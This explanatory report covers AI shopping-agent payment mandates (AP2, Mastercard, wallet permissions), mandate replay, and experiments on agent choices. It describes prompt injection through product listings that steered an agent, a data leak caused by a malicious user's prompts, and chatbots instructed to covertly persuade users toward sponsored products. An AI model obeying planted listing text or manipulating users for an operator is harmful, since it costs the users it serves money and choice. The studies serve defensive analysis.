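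Aave and CoW each published an account two days later. Aave blamed the lack of liquidity. Its post-mortem, which ChainCatcher reported in translation, attributes the harm to the quote the user accepted, not to price changes during execution. The ledger supports this, since the user received almost exactly the quoted amount. CoW wrote that "technically correct is not the ceiling we should be building toward" and put more weight on its own failures: the outdated gas limit, the solver that didn't deliver and the possible leak.

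Even at the best quotes, the user would have lost about $45 million, because nobody was offering close to $50 million worth of AAVE for immediate delivery. CoW's failures account for at most the remaining $5 million to $6 million, and perhaps less if the best route was unusable.

But a loyal executor could also have declined to fill the order, since the signature permitted the trade without requiring it. Compared with not trading, the loss is nearly the whole $50.4 million. Coin Metrics suggests splitting such a large order across exchanges and over time, though a solver couldn't do that with a fill-or-kill order.

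CoW argued that blocking such orders takes away a user's choice to accept a terrible price, which can matter in a market crash or when a token that should be worth a dollar loses its value. A solver can't easily tell a desperate seller from somebody who has misread a warning. In this case, though, the market price of AAVE was public, and the user was paying more than a thousand times that price.

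Aave's website compared the quote with the market price, but only to decide whether to show a warning. Ehsan1579 found that CoW's software made no such comparison and accepted a quote as reasonable if the network cost was positive and the output wasn't zero. A later check compared the order with the quote, but the order was bound to pass because the website had calculated its minimum from that quote. The signed minimum should have protected the user if the auction failed, but it was based on one solver's bad quote.

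Other software blocked such trades instead of only warning about them. Rekt reports that a free trading tool from the data site DefiLlama refused the same swap. Marc Zeller, a prominent Aave contributor who had recently announced his departure, said that Aave's previous website had blocked trades that lost more than about 30%, but that this limit no longer applied after the switch to CoW in December 2025.

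After the loss, Aave announced a feature that blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings. CoW removed the outdated gas limit and acknowledged in its post-mortem that the auction had no way to detect a solver that keeps winning without delivering.

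## What payment mandates and wallet permissions check for AI agents

In the Aave trade, the website calculated the minimum that the user signed. AI shopping agents work similarly, because the agent drafts the permission that the user approves. Google announced one protocol for such permissions, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). With the donation, Google released version 0.2, which lets agents buy things while the user is away, as Glenbrook's *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* notes.

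### One purchase under AP2

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and builds the cart. The merchant sells the product. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor charges it. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user approves the purchase, and it must run on predictable code with no language model. One company can fill several or all of these roles.

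AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats it as infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. AP2 therefore counts every agent as a potential attacker, which is the reason for the rule about the screen.

Each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. AP2's documentation uses the example of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers that cost $199. If the user is there to approve the final cart, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

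1. The agent communicates with the merchant and assembles a cart.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the item, the price and the terms of sale.
3. The agent chooses one of the user's payment methods and drafts both mandates. Each contains a digest of the signed checkout.
4. The trusted surface shows the user the contents of the mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both with the user's key.
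5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the current cart, then requests payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to the same checkout and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If anyone changes the item or price after step 4, the digests no longer match and the purchase fails.

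A user who will be away instead signs "open" mandates, which set limits for a later purchase. In the sneaker example, the agent may buy this item from this merchant for at most $200 within one hour. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its private key and presents them alongside the open ones.

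| | User approves the final cart | User signs limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | One specific purchase | Limits for a later purchase |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant checks | The cart matches the one the user signed | The cart matches the one the agent signed and obeys the user's limits on items and merchants |
| What the credential provider checks | The user signed this payment | The agent signed this payment and it obeys the user's limits on amount and payee |
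| Permitted set | One purchase | Every purchase within the limits |

The key that signs for the user may belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes both arrangements. In the first, the user has a digital credential from an issuer that merchants and payment companies trust. In the second, the company signs on the user's behalf after its own app obtains the user's consent. The agent must not have access to the signing key, but everyone else has to trust the company's word that the user agreed. If the company earns commissions on sales, it has a financial interest in the agent's choice and also vouches for the user's consent to it.

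### What the limits can express

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of limit for open Checkout Mandates: which merchants the agent may buy from, and which items it may buy in what quantity. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight, including a price range, a list of permitted payees, a window for the payment date, and a total budget for repeated purchases. Most of these limits are optional, so an open mandate can restrict the agent very little.

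Merchants match items by their identification numbers. A user can permit the red and the blue version of a shoe by listing both numbers, but can't ask for "comfortable" or "good value". AP2's documentation includes an example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but the user would have to replace "close to the main stage" with a list of acceptable tickets, and tickets may not have numbers before they go on sale.

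In an earlier version of AP2, the Intent Mandate could record such wishes as product categories, criteria such as refundability, and the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. This preserved more of what the user wanted, but a program can't reliably check whether a purchase fits a description in ordinary language. In version 0.2, developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify how to evaluate them. A verifier, such as a merchant's software, must treat any limit it doesn't recognize as failed.

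Even a precise list leaves the agent a choice. Suppose the user signs a list of three pairs of sneakers that would suit them equally well and cost $90, $120 and $199, with a limit of $200. An agent that buys the $199 pair passes every check, but the user pays $109 more than necessary. According to AP2's security page, an agent may choose badly, but the limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded". The limits do cap what the user can spend on the purchase, but the cap can be far above the price of the best option.

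The merchant checks the list of permitted items even though it profits from the sale. The credential provider normally sees only the Payment Mandate, so it can't catch a merchant that ignores the list. But in a dispute, an adjudicator can combine the two mandates and compare the user's list with the checkout that the merchant signed. This would give good evidence of cheating, provided the user notices and complains.

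AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about how to write amounts. The rules call for cents, and the sneaker example writes the $200 limit as 20000, but another example writes a limit as 100.50. If one company's software wrote a limit in cents and another's read it as dollars, a $200 limit would become $20,000.

### Hiding the options the agent did not use

A merchant could exploit a mandate that revealed everything the user would accept. AP2 therefore uses selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal only parts of a signed message without invalidating the signature.

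Suppose the user would accept either of two sneakers from either of two shops. The signed mandate lists each option as a digest of the option combined with a random number. To buy the red pair from the first shop, the agent gives that shop the details and random numbers for only that pair and that shop. The shop recomputes the two digests and finds them in the signed mandate. It can't read the other options, and the random numbers prevent it from guessing them, as they do in commit-and-reveal trades. The trusted surface may also add decoy digests to hide the number of options from the shop.

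AP2 requires the agent to reveal only what each recipient needs. The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't normally receive. The credential provider must see the limit to check the price against it. The payment processor also receives the Payment Mandate, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* notes that a merchant can act as its own processor. Such a merchant could learn the limit only after signing a price, too late to raise the price of that sale, but it could use the limit to set a higher price when the same customer returns.

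### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses similar signed credentials. Its draft specification, summarized in *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026), also distinguishes between users confirming the final purchase and users setting limits in advance. A final confirmation lasts about 15 minutes, while an advance permission lasts 24 hours to 30 days. After the agent chooses what to buy, its signature on the purchase lasts about five minutes.

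One of Mastercard's examples is a request to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. The specification treats product name, brand, colour and size as information only. The user can sign a list of allowed items, but in this example, software would check little beyond the retailer and the total.

Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, an agent signs its requests to a merchant, and the merchant checks the signature to confirm that they come from a trusted agent. Further signatures help the merchant recognize the customer and take payment.

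Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists three questions that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need answered: what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. The answers would show no violation by the agent that bought the $199 sneakers.

### Wallet permissions on blockchains

On a blockchain, the user's own account can check what the agent does. An ordinary account accepts any valid transaction signed with its private key, so an agent with that key can spend everything. A smart contract account instead runs a program that determines which signatures to accept and for what purpose, so the user can keep the main key and give the agent a more limited permission.

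A session key is a second key to the user's account, which the agent uses to sign. The user registers it with rules, for example that it may call only one exchange's contract, may spend up to 1,000 USDC and expires on Friday. The account rejects anything the agent signs with this key that breaks those rules.

With a conditional delegation, the user signs a message that names the agent and the conditions, and the agent submits this message with its transaction. Smart contracts then check the conditions. Some can compare the user's balance before and after the transaction, and cancel the whole transaction if the user received too little. A card mandate for buying shoes can't check the result this way, because the shoes arrive days after the payment.

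A periodic spending allowance lets the agent withdraw up to a set amount per period, such as 100 USDC per day. A contract tracks how much the agent has taken. If the allowance resets at midnight, the agent can take 100 USDC at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01. The allowance limits how much leaves the account, but doesn't ensure that the user gets anything worthwhile in return. Small losses can also add up over many permitted payments.

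The choice of conditions matters more than the type of permission. Suppose an agent may spend 20,000 USDC on ETH through one exchange, and the ETH must go to the user's account. If the permission doesn't require a minimum amount of ETH, the agent can set the swap's minimum to zero. In the pool from the earlier sandwich attack example, the user could then receive 0.89 ETH instead of 9.9. Requiring the swap to return at least 99% of the ETH due at an independently reported market price would prevent most of this loss, but the user could still lose about $200.

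The next table compares a wallet permission with an AP2 purchase in which the user signs limits in advance. "Enforced" means software rejects actions that break the limit, if the user has set one.

| What the user might care about | AP2 v0.2 | Wallet permission |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Enforced | Enforced |
| Merchant | Enforced through a list of permitted merchants | Enforced through a list of permitted addresses or contracts |
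| Item | Enforced by identification number; the item's title is only recorded | Enforced for tokens; usually absent for ordinary goods |
| Time | Expiry and payment date enforced; the agent chooses when to buy within those limits | Expiry enforced; the agent chooses when to act before then |
| Number of uses | Enforced for recurring payments; for a single purchase, verifiers may reject reuse but don't have to | Enforced by a counter or a spending total |
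| Quality | No rule; the merchant's description is only recorded | Absent for goods; a minimum return is enforceable for swaps |
| Reason for the choice | Absent | Absent |

### Retries and reused mandates

A wallet permission can reliably limit how many times it is used because the ledger runs transactions one at a time and every computer keeps the same running total. Card payments pass through separate companies, which may not know what the others have approved.

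Suppose the user's mandate allows one pair of sneakers for up to $200 from either of two shops. The agent orders from the first shop, but the connection drops before a receipt arrives. It then orders from the second shop, and both orders go through. The user has paid $398 for two pairs, even though each purchase was within the limit. Neither shop can know about the other order.

Under AP2, an agent that has presented a mandate must wait for a signed rejection receipt before using the same permission again. The specification also requires the agent's developer to protect these receipts from tampering by the language model. However, credential providers, card networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates but are not required to. Preventing a double purchase therefore depends mainly on the agent's own software, although AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. The credential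 provider is better placed to prevent one, since it must approve both payments if they use the same card.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, February 2026) analysed this problem before the release of AP2 version 0.2. Agents often retry failed requests, run several tasks in parallel and pass work to other agents, so a mandate can arrive twice by accident. An attacker can also send a valid mandate to a different merchant, or copy one from debugging logs. The paper found that the version of AP2 it studied didn't require verifiers to accept each mandate only once, or to check that it was being used for the intended task and merchant.

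They proposed placing a verifier between the agent and the merchant. It runs three checks and blocks the request if any of them fails:

1. It checks the signature and rejects mandates older than a set limit, such as 60 seconds.
2. It computes a digest of the task, agent, merchant and type of action from the actual request, and compares it with the digest in the signed mandate.
3. It looks up the mandate's single-use number in a register. If the number is new, the verifier records it in the same indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

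Lan and colleagues tested the verifier on simulated attacks, with and without the last two checks.

| Checks performed | Same mandate sent again | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Plus single-use number | Blocked | Accepted |
| Plus task and merchant | Accepted | Blocked |
| Plus both | Blocked | Blocked |

The full verifier blocked every attack, and the version with only signature and expiry checks blocked none. This follows almost directly from the design, because each attack relies on a particular check being missing. The test shows that the two added checks do different jobs. It doesn't measure how often real agents reuse mandates or how well the system would work with real payment companies.

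The measurements of time and memory are more informative. At 10,000 requests per second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 milliseconds for the signature check that any verifier would have to do. The register needed at most about 12 megabytes, but the experiment lasted only ten seconds, so the register never held more than about 100,000 numbers. At the same rate, a 60-second limit would require about 72 megabytes.

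Version 0.2 closes much of the second gap, since each final mandate applies to one signed checkout from one merchant. The first gap is harder to close. A dishonest agent can sign two different final mandates under the same open mandate instead of resending one. If each has its own single-use number, the register accepts both. To prevent this, the credential provider would have to keep a record of each open mandate until it expires. At the rate in the eBay test, this would take about 4 gigabytes for mandates that last an hour and 3 terabytes for mandates that last 30 days. A payment company could store either amount, so AP2 could reasonably require verifiers to enforce single use.

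Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop someone from manipulating a legitimate agent into obtaining and using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tests a shopping agent built on AP2 against this kind of attack.

### Does approving every cart solve the problem?

The simplest response is to have the user approve every final cart. Mastercard recommends this when the user is available, saying the agent then "facilitates but does not decide". The user sees the item, merchant and price before signing. The agent can't later substitute a more expensive product, and a second order needs a second approval. Many people may prefer this anyway. Mastercard reports that only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

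But the agent searches the market and chooses what goes in the cart before the user sees it. In the earlier flight example, the agent could show the traveller only the $590 flight. If the traveller thinks the price is reasonable and signs, every field in the mandate is correct, but the traveller still loses $170.

The signed mandate permits only the $590 flight the agent chose, so the loss appears to be zero when measured against the best outcome the signature allowed. For cart approvals, the benchmark therefore has to be based on the user's original request and the options available at the time.

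Approval can also make it harder for the user to dispute a purchase. The earlier version of AP2 described a case where an agent puts blue shoes in the cart instead of red ones and the user approves the cart without noticing. It listed the signed cart as the key evidence in the dispute. That list was only guidance, and card networks set their own liability rules, but the user's signature clearly helps the merchant.

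A manipulated agent could also exploit the approval screen. In one of AP2's examples, the agent sends the trusted surface the mandates to sign and, separately, text for the confirmation screen, such as "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150. If the trusted surface displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates, the agent could show the user one purchase and get a signature for another. AP2's description of the purchase calls for the trusted surface to display the contents of the mandates themselves, which would prevent this. Users can still approve terrible terms that are clearly displayed, as the Aave user did.

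A merchant can give the user more choice. In the concert example from the earlier version of AP2, three kinds of seat meet the request, and the merchant decides whether to ask the user to choose or to supply the cheapest. Under version 0.2, a merchant can still bring the user back if the request is too vague. But a merchant will offer only its own products, so the user still depends on the agent to compare merchants.

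An approval screen could also list the alternatives the agent rejected, with their prices. This would help if the agent was honest but had misjudged what the user wanted, but a dishonest agent could leave the best alternative off the list.

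## Choosing among permitted purchases: experiments with AI shopping agents

A payment mandate can check the price, the merchant and the item number, but the agent still has to compare the options. Researchers have tested how well AI agents do this when a marketplace, a seller or the agent's own operator would profit from a worse choice.

### Marketplaces with favourites

*CAVEAT* provides the most direct measurement because each of its tasks has exactly one best answer. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University built nine working imitations of online marketplaces, including sites for lodging, general retail, food delivery and freelance services. In each of 52 tasks, the user states hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and comparative preferences, such as the cheapest or the lightest. Of about 70 products on offer, only one meets every requirement and is best on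 every preference. The agent searches, compares and checks out on its own, and a run succeeds only if the agent buys that product.

Each marketplace has two versions with identical products, prices and facts. One is neutral, while the other uses eight common sales techniques to promote six products, which the researchers picked at random from those that were not the best answer. They left out fake reviews, invented discounts and other falsehoods, so an agent that reads carefully can always find the relevant facts before paying.

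Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version with the sales techniques. Every family did worse with the sales techniques, by 37 to 79 percentage points. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Most of the failed runs ended with the agent buying one of the six promoted products. Agents bought one of them in 1.3% of runs in the neutral version and in 62.8% when the marketplace promoted them. These products also served the user poorly. The researchers scored each purchase by squaring the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. If the limit is $1,000 and the cheapest suitable laptop costs $700, a buyer who pays $850 gets half the possible saving and scores 0.25. Failed purchases in the promoted version averaged about 0.11, equivalent to paying $900 in this example.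 A purchase that broke a hard requirement scored zero, so the average doesn't show how many of the failures a mandate would have stopped.

On a real marketplace, the promoted product is sometimes the best one. The experiment excludes such cases, so it measures what happens when the platform's interest conflicts with the user's, but not how often the two conflict.

### One technique at a time

The researchers also switched on each technique alone in the general-retail marketplace, with 60 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort for each.

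| Technique | What the agent encounters | Runs that bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neutral results | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Promoted products in labelled slots near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Promoted products first in the default order | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | The full price appears only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselected extras or upgrades | 90.0% |
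| Promotional framing | Discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Extra steps to reach or choose other products | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Badges and prominent reviews | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and social proof | Low-stock and popularity notices | 98.3% |
| All eight | | 51.7% |

The techniques that determine what the agent sees first cause the largest drops. The effects at the bottom of the table amount to only one to three runs out of 60, so chance could explain them. The drops from the eight techniques used separately add up to 105 percentage points, but using all eight together causes a drop of only 48, which suggests that they exploit the same few weaknesses.

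### Why the agents chose badly

After reading 200 of the agents' records, the researchers identified three recurring failures and tested each with a separate experiment.

Agents often stopped searching too early. In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot and changed nothing else. When the product was in its normal position, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. An agent that stops at the first acceptable product will do well if the results are in a neutral order, but badly if a seller can pay to be first.

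The agents also ranked preferences that the user had left unranked. When a user wanted a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, the agents tended to favour whichever quality the user had mentioned first. In 45 of 50 runs, of the products they had inspected, they bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference. When the researchers reversed the order, the agents followed the new order in 41 of 50 runs. Nobody gains from this habit by itself, but it shows how easily an irrelevant detail can settle a tradeoff the user left open.

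The third failure was deciding before establishing the facts. In 23 runs, the agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading or forgetting something, most often because it confused the list price with the price the user would pay. Drip pricing exploits this confusion. For example, a laptop might appear in the results at $700 but cost $900 with the memory the user asked for. When drip pricing was the only technique switched on, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model in the same family, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the misleading first price.

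### Page 1 of 88

In the hardest test, each search returned 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, now at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral version. With the sales techniques switched on, it stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought a product that met every hard requirement but was not the best. It could still sort and filter the results.

*CAVEAT* did not involve payment mandates, but all 50 purchases would have satisfied a mandate that listed only the hard requirements. A verifier can check "a laptop under $1,000" from the cart alone, but checking "the cheapest suitable laptop" also requires information about what else was for sale. The merchant has that information but may be promoting the more expensive laptop. To sign a lower price limit, the user would first have to know roughly what the best laptop costs, which is part of what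 the agent was supposed to find out.

### More reasoning and a stricter procedure

More reasoning helped when the catalogue was small. In the general-retail marketplace with all eight techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium effort, but did no better at high effort. But at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 50 large-catalogue runs, so extra reasoning doesn't help much if the agent never looks beyond the first page.

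The researchers then changed the harness, the software through which the model operates the browser. Their version makes the agent list the user's requirements and preferences before browsing, and keeps this list fixed. It also offers a checking tool the agent can call before paying to show that it has searched widely enough and that no unresolved fact could change the choice. For comparison, they gave other agents similar advice as ordinary written instructions.

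| Test | Ordinary harness | With written advice | With the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort, about 70 products | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, 2,112 products | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The new harness took 2.6 times as long to run as the ordinary one. The written advice made agents work almost as long as the new harness did, so extra time alone doesn't explain the difference in success rates. In the large catalogue, the checking tool alone raised the success rate to 66.7%, while the fixed list alone raised it to only 6.7%.

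These gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers designed the harness around failures they had seen in the same marketplaces. The large-catalogue figures come from only 15 runs each. In a small check on the lodging site, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Terra's successes from 2 to 6 of 12 runs. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached a success rate of only 4.2% with the harness, and 22.9% after the researchers trained it to follow the procedure. The harness also depends on the operator wanting the agent to choose well, and an operator that earned commissions could leave it out.

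### Position, badges and wording

Agents can favour products for irrelevant reasons even if the marketplace isn't promoting anything. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by showing agents a page with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, so they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

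They used a standard model of choice in which each product j has a score U, and the agent picks it with probability

exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

A feature that adds β to the score multiplies the product's odds by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the badge "Overall Pick" has a β of 0.80, which raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 20%. The score falls as the price rises, so one can calculate the price increase that would bring the chance back to 10%.

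| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are rough because about two-thirds of the prices in the experiment stayed within 35% of the original, so any claim about doubling a price extends the formula well beyond most of the data. The effect of position is clear even without converting it to money, since Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner.

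The "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product, whereas sponsored placement was the most damaging technique in *CAVEAT*. The two results are compatible because a sponsored slot combines a label with a prominent position, and Allouah and colleagues held the position constant and measured only the label. An advertiser that buys a place in the top row probably gains far more from the position than it loses from the label.

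The preferences differed between models and between versions of the same model. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top one. The model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the products on the page were the same. The same signed mandate could therefore lead to different purchases after an update to the user's agent.

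Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove its effect. Telling them to also prioritize price worked better. A 10% price cut normally raised a product's odds by about 20%, but with this instruction it raised them by 81% to 165%, depending on the model. The "Overall Pick" badge lost most of its influence, but the agents still had some preference for certain positions. Position and badges also affected the agents' choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

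Most of these results can't show how much a user loses, because the agents were buying for a "typical person" with no stated preferences, so there is no best choice to compare theirs with. The exception is a set of tests in which the products were identical but one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. Older models failed more often, sometimes because they treated the lower price as a display error. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

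In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) came closer to measuring the loss in money. They gave agents two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sales sentence to one. They then raised that product's price until the agents chose it only half the time. For each of six kinds of wording, agents chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

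Part of such a premium may be reasonable, since a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is some information about it. But one of the largest premiums came from "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival product was described as returned by 1 out of 10 buyers. The two descriptions mean the same thing, so a user whose agent pays more for the first gets nothing for the extra money.

### Listings written to manipulate the agent

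A seller can also put instructions for the agent in a product description. *Whispers of Wealth* tested this on a shopping agent that used AP2 and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary listings, the agent never ranked an unsuitable product first in ten trials. With the manipulated listing, it ranked the attacker's product first in all ten, and six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's request. The mandates remained cryptographically valid throughout.

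Ten trials of a single request can't show how often such attacks would succeed in general. The test measured which product the agent ranked first, but a user who looked at the list could still have picked another. In a separate test, prompts from a malicious user led the agent to expose another customer's data in two of ten trials, but this is a breach of access rules rather than extraction within permitted bounds.

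Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, followed up with far more trials and a subtler method. They added a factual claim to a listing, but no text instructing the agent. On one of Google's models, the claim moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts. The method had some success on all 17 Google models they tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. Developers can apparently train models to resist it.

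The resulting cart matches the merchant's listing exactly, so software cannot detect a problem from the signed record. Louck and colleagues therefore have software flag spending that the user's request did not authorize and ask the user to confirm it. If the user states a budget, the software does not need to ask about purchases within it, but a seller could presumably still steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget.

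### Agents that work for the seller

In the experiments so far, the agent had nothing to gain from choosing badly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when the agent's operator wants to sell particular products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books the system retrieved counted as sponsored, and in some groups the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

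Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and named the books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows what share of the books they named were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
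| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so position alone had little effect on people. The instruction to persuade accounted for nearly all the difference. The reduction from the warning and labels was too small to rule out chance.

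The chatbots rarely invented facts, so a check for false statements would have missed most of their persuasion. They praised the sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on each, and added reservations about the others. Adding reservations was the technique most closely associated with success, but the researchers did not vary the techniques separately and can't be sure it was the cause.

Participants made the final choice themselves, much like a user who approves every cart, but this did not protect them from an agent that controlled how they saw the alternatives.

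The experiment can't show how much worse off the persuaded participants were. Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction, but the test is too coarse to detect many losses. For example, it misses the loss to someone who values the sponsored book at $2 but would have valued their own choice at $4, because they would keep either book. It also misses the loss to someone who values the two at 30 and 80 cents, because they would take the dollar either way.

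After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. This could mean that some people realized they had chosen a worse book, or only that they disliked being manipulated. The stakes were low, since nobody paid for a book and most people preferred a dollar to the book they had picked.

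### Commissions in travel advice

Travel agents have a more familiar conflict of interest, because hotels and airlines pay them different commissions. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, simulated a travel agent with a small language model whose instructions were to maximize commission. The model recommended packages and wrote a message about each one to a traveller, who was also simulated. A second model read the message and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seemed, and how urgent the offer felt. A fixed formula then decided whether the traveller accepted:

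(value − price) + effect of the message ≥ the traveller's threshold.

The message could raise or lower a package's apparent value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, which is $50 on a budget of $1,000. Suppose a traveller with that budget accepts only packages worth at least $100 more than they cost. The traveller would reject a package worth $80 more than its price, but would accept it if the message added $20 to its apparent value.

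For comparison, the same traveller considered the same package with only a plain statement of its price, extras and commission rate. In 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when one model played the reader and by 3.50 points when another did. The second result rests on five cases and was not significant, but a larger sample of 270 pairs showed a significant increase of 2.96 points.

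Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would be misleading because the 143 pairs include only packages close to the traveller's threshold, where a message can change the decision. The rate across all sessions would be lower, perhaps much lower.

It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the commission. The plain statement differed from the sales message in style and length, and it disclosed the commission rate. A message from a model trying to help the traveller might have raised acceptance just as much, but the paired test did not include one. Each comparison also kept the package the same, so the test did not measure whether the agent chose packages that paid it more, which matters more to a user who has signed a travel budget.

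Finally, an extra acceptance isn't necessarily a loss, since the traveller in the example gets a trip worth $80 more than it cost. Whether that is worse than the benchmark outcome depends on what else was available and on whether the formula resembles how people value trips.

### The question the agent does not ask

An agent can influence a choice before it recommends anything, through the questions it asks the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) isolated this effect by splitting the work between two models. One asked a simulated user a single question. The other made the recommendation based on the products, the question and the answer, but had no information about which product was sponsored.

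In one example, headphones A and B each have scores out of ten for three features:

| | Price | Feature 1 | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose B is sponsored, and the questioner asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A and B have the same battery life, so the question only gives the user a chance to favor comfort, B's strength. One user cares mostly about feature 1, a little about comfort and least about battery life. Another cares mostly about comfort. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. By the study's formula, B is the better product for the second user, with a value of 0.80 against 0.53 for A. For the first user, B is worth only 0.52, against 0.76 for A.

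Li ran 40 such cases with three kinds of questioner. A neutral questioner led to the sponsored product in 40% of cases. A questioner that knew the platform would benefit from one product, but was told to remain helpful, also led to it in 40%, and asked about both important features in 39 of the 40 cases. A questioner explicitly told to leave out the rival's strength led to the sponsored product in 70%. Compared with the neutral questioner, it gave the user a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none.

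The explicit instruction caused harm, but the mild one had no effect. Knowing about a commercial interest did not by itself make this model ask biased questions, so the experiment shows what an operator could make an agent do rather than what agents do unprompted. The losses are also artificial, because Li invented the users' preferences and the formula for their satisfaction, and all 40 cases follow the same simple pattern of two products with opposite strengths.

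Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators might require companies to separate recommendations from commercial interests. Li's result still exposes a weakness in this safeguard. The recommender was already separate and followed the evidence correctly, but someone with an interest in the outcome had chosen the evidence.

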